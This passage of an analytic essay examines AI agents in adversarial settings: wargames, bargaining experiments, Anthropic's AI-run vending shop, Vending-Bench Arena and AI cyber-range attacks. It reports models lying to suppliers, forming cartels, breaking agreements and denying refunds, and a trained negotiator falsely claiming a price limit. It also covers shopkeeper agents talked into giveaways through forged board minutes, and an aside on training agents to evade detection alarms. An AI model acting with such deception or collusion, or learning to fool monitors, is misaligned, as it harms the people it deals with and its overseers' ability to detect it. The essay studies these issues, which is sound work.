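GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, and without a deadline it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of those games, it had spent 18 turns acting no more aggressively than it announced. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built up its reputation on purpose. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios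 may have contributed to the change.

Winning these games is a questionable measure of skill in a crisis, because a real government would regard many of the victories as disasters. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, and no model ever made even a minimal concession.

The reputation results come from games between models, and Claude's tactic worked because its opponents didn't learn from a pattern they could see. People might have stopped trusting its announcements after the second or third surprise. Testing this would take a long series of games in which the same people play against the same agent, under a name they recognise from earlier games.

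## Bargaining and running a shop

A shopkeeper deals with the same customers every week, and they remember which stories got them a discount. The goal is also vaguer than winning a board game, since a high profit this month may reduce goodwill next month, and a bad purchase may not show in the accounts for weeks. Haggling over a single price is the easiest part of commerce for researchers to score.

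### Dividing a surplus

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $50 for a used desk and the seller will accept no less than $30. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $20 difference is the surplus they divide. At $36, the buyer gains $14, or 70% of the surplus, and the seller gains $6.

Neither side knows the other's limit, so the first offer is risky. A buyer who opens at $45 can get at most a quarter of the surplus. One who opens at $5 may drive the seller away, leaving both with nothing. If the buyer's limit were $28, no price would suit both sides, and the sensible result would be no deal.

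A researcher who sets both limits can score the outcome exactly, which nobody can do in a real sale.

### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents did all the bargaining. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents posted offers and negotiated on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

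Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, though only one run counted. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

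People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's deals at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real preference. But these participants had seen the results of all four runs side by side, and a customer outside the experiment couldn't make that comparison. If customers can't tell that an agent bargains badly, they won't complain, and its developer loses a signal that might have replaced a verifier.

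Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did so earned about $6 more per item, but almost all of the extra $6 was associated with their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. These sellers may have owned more valuable things, or asking for more may itself have been the tactic that worked.

### Opening high

The evidence for high opening prices is better in simulated sales. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 bargained with one another 15,000 times over 600 products. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 captured 77% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of possible deals, more than any other seller.

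Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers, and it got the smallest share of the surplus (24%) and closed the smallest share of possible deals (86%). Holding firm therefore didn't seem to lose buyers deals, but it may have lost sellers some. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly and closed the smallest share of possible deals of any seller (91.7%), while o3 made the largest concessions after its high opening. Five models are too few to show whether o3 succeeded because of its opening price or its later concessions. All five had the same written advice to open aggressively.

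A strong bargainer could also push others into deals they should have refused. For a third of the products, no price suited both sides. GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3.

### When the reward can't recognise a bad deal

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small models to negotiate, first by imitating a stronger model's negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The reward was

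R = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c + s,

where a and b measure whether the model used the software correctly, c measures whether its offers were consistent, and s is its share of the surplus. If the talks fail, s is 0. It is also 0 if the model accepts a price beyond its own limit.

Suppose a seller with a limit of $30 meets a buyer who can pay no more than $28. If the seller does everything else correctly, walking away and selling at a $2 loss both earn a reward of 1.5. If the buyer could pay $50, selling at $31 would earn 1.55. Under this reward, closing a deal is never worse than walking away and is sometimes better, so training favours closing.

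The smaller model's behaviour as a seller fits this explanation. Before training, it accepted a losing price from GPT-4.1 in 4% of the cases where no good deal existed. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 4%. Its share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that does distinguish a bad deal from no deal:

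R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's limit, C the seller's limit and P the price. Buying the desk for $36 scores 0.7, and walking away scores 0. If the buyer's limit is $28, even the lowest price the seller can accept, $30, scores −1. An offer above the buyer's limit also ends the talks with a score of −1.

Researchers trained a buyer based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model against a seller that used the same model. The buyer soon learned to open low, and then opened so low that many talks failed. It raised its opening offers for a while, then lowered them again, but this time it kept closing about 90% of deals. For one product, the buyer's limit was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its next turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30, after falsely claiming that it could go no higher.

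| Average reward against this seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar model | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| Familiar model, begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Familiar model, insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Familiar model, stubborn | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.37 |

The result against GPT-5.4 matters most because the buyer was not trained against that model. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.41 both for all talks and for completed deals alone. Both figures cannot be right, because a quarter of the talks failed and should have counted as zero in the overall average. If 0.41 covers only completed deals, the trained buyer averaged about 0.31 across all talks and GPT-5.4 about 0.17, which is still a large gap.

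None of these sellers learned from one negotiation to the next. When the stubborn seller did agree to a deal, the trained buyer got only 13% of the surplus. A supplier who discovered this would have good reason to be stubborn every time.

Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward for both the bad deals and the lost surplus, but comparing the two experiments also casts doubt on its role in the lost surplus. Liu and colleagues' buyer also earned nothing by walking away from a possible deal, yet it learned to hold out. The different opponents, models or amounts of training may explain the different results.

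A company that trained an AI buyer on its own purchases wouldn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, but it could still reward the cheapest of several attempts to buy the same item. Getting those attempts would be harder, since real suppliers won't keep repeating the same negotiation.

### Claude's shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claude owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claude, acted as the wholesaler.

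The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But Anthropic reports that employees talked it into issuing discount codes and giving away goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee had requested a cube as a joke, and others then requested them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

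Claudius also made mistakes without being manipulated. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, it agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

The shop lost money, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's shop agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

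### A manager, better records and a second attempt

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

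Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business installed machines in New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the new procedures and research tools, and little to the chief executive, Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same blind spots.

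Employees could still fool them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. Another time, an employee's unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name led Claudius to announce that a human colleague had won the job.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic then invited outsiders to try. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes a reporter's three weeks with Claudius in the newspaper's newsroom. The trial began with $1,000 and the older model. While only a few people had access, Claudius firmly refused to order a PlayStation.

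Nearly 70 journalists then joined the chat. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another made up a company rule requiring it to stop charging, and it dropped all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

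The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash, held out for a while. The journalist behind the Soviet story came back with forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fraudulent, and Cash demanded confirmation from a board member. After more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

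In this case the agents had spotted the lie but then convinced themselves it wasn't one, so a better lie detector wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the model lost track of its goals because so much conversation had built up, and Anthropic said that this model had fewer safeguards than the public version. The first explanation is plausible but uncertain. In simulations of a vending business, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops, but found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up.

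### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of that simulation, has each model run a vending machine for a simulated year. A model starts with $500, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

Scores have risen quickly, but the models still have plenty of room to improve. In February 2026, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times as much as the best model. That figure is a calculation, and a person who had to discover the good products and suppliers along the way might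 earn less.

### Cartels and broken promises

In the Arena version, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Each model therefore faces opponents that can adapt or cooperate. Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this setting. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (April 2026) relayed a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, who has a stake in the result, that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

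Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model joined fewer cartels and largely stopped using deceit, but also earned less. It may have earned less because it was weaker at this kind of work rather than because it was more honest, since it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, one of Andon's robotics tests. Another reason, according to a post by Andon's co-founder that Backlist reproduces, is that Opus 4.8 was less robust against adversarial agents.

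Deceptive behavior reappeared in June with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In the Arena, it was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing.

The July round put Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose this for a week, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices.

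Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. But that is also its score from running a machine without rivals, so the figure doesn't show whether breaking promises increased its profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers and ignored refund requests, but cautions that a model might behave differently in a live business. Anthropic's tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models.

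### Why the shops lost money

Weak tools and records explain the simplest losses. An agent that can't see what it paid for a tungsten cube can easily sell it at a loss, and showing it the purchase price is an easy fix. But Anthropic changed the model and the tools in the same phase, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Most of the giveaways seem to result from training models to be accommodating. Claudius refused to sell dangerous goods to the same employees who got free snacks from it, and it kept offering discounts while agreeing that they made no sense. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness made the models act like a friend who wants to be nice. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Before training, their buyer got only 24% of the surplus in the deals it closed and sometimes offered more than its own limit. After 60 iterations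 of training with a different reward, it outbargained much larger models.

In simulations, leading models from 2026 no longer seem too kind to run a shop, and several of them lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. Developers now have to worry about agents being too ruthless as well as too kind.

The remaining weakness is strategic skill. In Project Deal, Opus got better prices than Haiku with the same tools and clients. Andon co-founder Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the company's agents are very good at a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

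AI-run shops also fail when nobody is trying to cheat them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report that a shop run by one of Andon Labs' agents had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start real businesses, and eight of those listed on its page had each made zero to four sales and lost $18 to $503. Most new businesses run by people also start slowly, and some AI-run ones do better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a promising first two weeks at a café in Stockholm.

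These newer results don't show whether an agent could now withstand the newsroom's attempts to trick it, because simulated suppliers don't compare notes on which stories worked, as journalists can. But a shop doesn't have to rely on its agent's judgment alone. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the software blocked any offer below the seller's limit. A similar rule in the newsroom shop's checkout would have made the forged minutes nearly useless, though a person would have had to approve every clearance sale.

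## Attacking defended computer networks

Claudius had to defend its shop against people's schemes, but in computer security tests the AI agent is usually the attacker. To steal a company's data, it has to break in, move from one machine to the next, and finish before anyone removes it. When someone is defending the network, an intrusion is the closest of these cases to a long campaign against alert opponents.

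### What a cyber range leaves out

Evaluators can't have an agent attack a real company, so they build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

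Most of the differences between this range and a real company help the attacker. The range's builders planted a route for the agent to find. Nobody watches the network, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. It also learns quickly whether each step has worked. An undefended range therefore gives AI agents fast feedback and no opponent, the two conditions under which they do best.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

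Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. The difference between 2 and 3 completions in 10 attempts is too small to show that either model is better.

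A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing six runs out of ten. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three runs out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. As with forecasting, much of this skill seems to have come from general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

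AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and this time nobody planted a way in. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

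| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve of its runs.

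The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

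Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Finding a route that nobody has planned is fairly open-ended, but the models could always check whether an idea worked by trying it.

### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. A mistake in the range's network configuration also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a network than of their ability to get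 into one.

Zorz lists other simplifications. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network is easier to attack in one way, because there is less to explore, but harder in another, because there are fewer ways in.

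The most important test condition for the proposed limit is that no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion, though Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines. AISI acknowledges that the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network.

Meeting OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability doesn't show that a model can attack a network while defenders are watching it. A model can meet the threshold by devising and carrying out new attacks from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a general goal, but a target can be hardened, meaning well built and well configured, without anyone watching it. AISI considers that its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

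Another evaluator, Irregular, measured the ability to avoid detection separately and found almost no improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that evasion scores went from 51% to 52%, while scores rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses. This is one comparison between two models, but evasion is the skill that matters most against a defender.

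Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's results. The two may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error made its range easier than planned.

### When someone defends

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine, which one agent defended while another attacked the opposing team's machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Teams earned points for breaking in and for keeping their own services running.

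| Outcome, out of 46 teams | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a weakness and kept services up throughout | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders fixed weaknesses significantly more often than attackers broke in (p = 0.019). This advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services fully running to count as successful, because 14 of the 25 that fixed weaknesses lost some service. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the weakness and broke something that worked. A company would care about this because an agent that takes down the payment system to keep intruders out also causes damage.

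The comparison is a little unfair to the defence, however. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72%), but defenders got no credit for machines that survived only because the attacker made no progress. But the short matches favoured defenders, who began with full control of their machine, while attackers had only its address and 15 minutes. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches didn't test them entirely on their own.

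In April 2026, some of the same researchers ran longer contests on larger networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI attacker on undefended ranges, where its success varied from 41% to 100%. When they added AI defenders that could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%.

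On a cyber range modelled on military intelligence work, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. On a simulated company network, the AI defender made the attack three times slower and cut the number of captured machines by 45%, but couldn't stop it.

As with the newsroom's forged minutes, detecting the attack was not enough. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one but did worse on the company network. It removed malicious software, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

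These contests support the claim that an active opponent makes the task much harder for an AI attacker. But the defenders also repaired weaknesses, and a repaired machine is a fixed obstacle like those in Zero Energy, so the results don't separate the effect of an adapting opponent from the effect of a better-built network. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the smaller model, so they have an interest in showing that AI defenders work.

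The results also pose a problem for a general version of the proposed limit. The opponent that stopped the attacker was itself an AI agent, and it succeeded in an adversarial setting against an intruder whose next move it couldn't know.

### Real networks

ARTEMIS is a system in which several AI agents work together. In 2025 its developers compared it with ten security professionals at finding weaknesses on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

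Testing on that large, untidy network answers some of the objections to cyber ranges, but the test still had no defender. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the paper on ARTEMIS, reports that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The human testers also had at most ten hours of active work, while professional tests usually take one or two weeks. There were only ten human testers, too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

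Criminals and spies attack networks without asking for approval. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in what it called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. According to CovertSwarm, a security company that reviewed the report, AI handled 80–90% of the tactical work across 30 targets. CovertSwarm considered the threat real but the headlines exaggerated, and it questioned Anthropic's view of who was responsible.

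The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic then noticed the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected. It also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Without a reliable verifier, the people running the attack had to check Claude's results.

The campaign ended because the model's provider was monitoring its use, so it is weak evidence of how well the targets' own security teams could have coped. A provider cannot cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, but cautioned that they might take longer to match the latest jumps.

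Real-world attacks took longer to increase than the test results might suggest. In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave attackers no new abilities, and the weaknesses involved were already known.

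This suggests that many attackers don't need to outwit an alert defender. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, who blamed the growing risk on vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". During security evaluations in the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means.

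### What an alert defender would change

On an undefended range, a failed attempt costs the agent only time and money. On a defended network, every attempt gives someone a chance to notice. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each attempt at a step has a 2% chance of provoking a response that ends the attack. An agent that succeeds at every step on its first attempt will finish with probability

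0.98³² ≈ 0.52.

An agent that needs five attempts at each step makes 160 attempts in all, and its chance of finishing is

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Without a defender, both agents would complete the range every time, though the second would take longer. An agent with a perfect score on Zero Energy could therefore have either a good or a very poor chance against a security team that responds.

Even the poor chance may be enough for some attackers. If the second agent attacks 30 such companies and they don't warn one another, it has about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. That would be enough for a criminal who will take a ransom from any company, but not for a spy who needs the plans of one particular company and may find its defenders more alert after the first failure.

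The proposed limit has not been refuted in this domain, mainly because nobody has published a test of the strongest AI attackers against live defenders. The published tests with live defenders used earlier models. Irregular's flat evasion scores are another reason to expect agents to perform worse on defended networks.

The limits that people could test have not lasted. In April, AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it planned cyber ranges with stronger security, active monitoring, and people or software responding in real time. By December, models had overcome the stronger security. It would be rash to treat active monitoring as a permanent barrier just because no one has tested agents against it. But all the obstacles that models overcame this year were fixed, and an agent could probe them for hours without consequence, so these results are only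 moderate evidence of how agents would do against defenders who respond.

Stealth also looks partly trainable. A developer could use detection software as a verifier, subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each alarm the software records. The agent might learn to avoid those particular alarms, much as the hidden-role players learned what would fool Gemma, but still be caught by a person who finds something odd in the records days later. Defenders can train their agents too, although many companies will be slow to adopt the better defences.

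According to Thesis9, AISI will run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. This should allow breaking in to be measured separately from moving around once inside. Measuring the effect of a defender would require a security team that can respond, preferably the same team over several attacks so that it can learn the agent's habits.

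## How human experts do in the same settings

A company's security team has much the same trouble learning from experience as an AI agent attacking the company. The team can study the intruders it catches, but it may never find out about the ones it misses. If people learn as badly as agents do in such settings, the proposed limit on agents could be real without giving people an advantage.

### When experience teaches

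The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly linked to the judgment that led to it, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*). The paper gives the example of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

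Hogarth and colleagues trace wickedness to a mismatch between the situation where people learn something and the one where they use it. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done. Changing environments are also likely to be wicked, unless people can learn the pattern of change, as they can with the seasons. An adaptive opponent changes the environment on purpose, and a liar gives false feedback, so bargaining and network defence are probably wicked for people as well as for agents.

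Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes, such as those of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. For example, nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can't tell which of their intuitions come from skill.

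These conditions closely resemble Karpathy's requirements for training an AI system by practice. An environment can offer reliable cues even when there is an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare among the environments where good moves reliably improve the chance of success, even though the outcome is uncertain. A poker player can practise over thousands of hands, but few generals fight enough wars to learn this way. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein consider the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events practically unpredictable.

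### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years. *Expert Political Judgment* describes the method. For a typical question, experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

The experts were overconfident, and specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed events would keep happening at their past rate. But the study did not show that experts were no better than chance, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the comparison to chimpanzees throwing darts made in some popular accounts.

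It also gave experts little reason to do their best. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that it had no public winners and that Tetlock had to promise participants anonymity. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a real contest between five research teams. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

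The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method beat the simple average of untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about another 10%. The largest gain, about 35%, came from better ways of combining forecasts. One way was to move the average further from 50%, because forecasters who know different things are each too cautious. For instance, squaring the odds turns a 70% forecast (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9).

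The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams each year. These "superforecasters" didn't fall back towards the average, although some experts had attributed their success to luck and predicted that they would. Political forecasting is therefore a skill that people can improve, at least up to a year ahead. The results don't show that the same methods would have helped the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, who were often forecasting events three or five years away.

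### Fund managers

Fund managers receive a clear score, but few beat the market for long. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) compares active funds, whose managers choose the investments, with funds that track an index. These are the results after fees for funds that buy shares in large US companies.

| Type of fund | Active funds at the end of 2005 | Survived to the end of 2025 | Survived and beat index funds |
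|---|---|---|---|
| Value (cheaper shares) | 380 | 40.8% | 10.0% |
| Growth (fast-growing companies) | 472 | 34.1% | 1.5% |
| Blend (a mixture) | 485 | 36.5% | 6.4% |

Counting every closed fund as a failure may be a little harsh, but no more than about a quarter of the surviving funds of any type beat the index funds. Fees don't fully explain this either. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* that 71% of equity mutual funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years, even before fees were deducted. Their employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, has an interest in this finding because it sells indexes, but Morningstar's independent figures are consistent with it.

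Past success is also a poor guide to which managers have skill. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* that only 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. But over the shorter period from 2023 to 2025, 49% stayed in the top half, compared with 25% expected by chance.

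Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to the end of 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three years. Only 6% of the funds that began in the top quarter stayed there. Changing fashions in the market may explain both results better than luck does. An investor who learned from the first period would have picked the wrong funds in the second, so this is a good example of a wicked environment.

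### Undetected lies and missed agreements

People are barely better than chance at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who decided in real time without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

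Human lie detection is even less useful when lies are rare. Suppose a supplier makes 100 statements and 10 are lies. A typical judge will suspect about 5 of the lies and 35 of the true statements, so only about one suspicion in eight will be correct.

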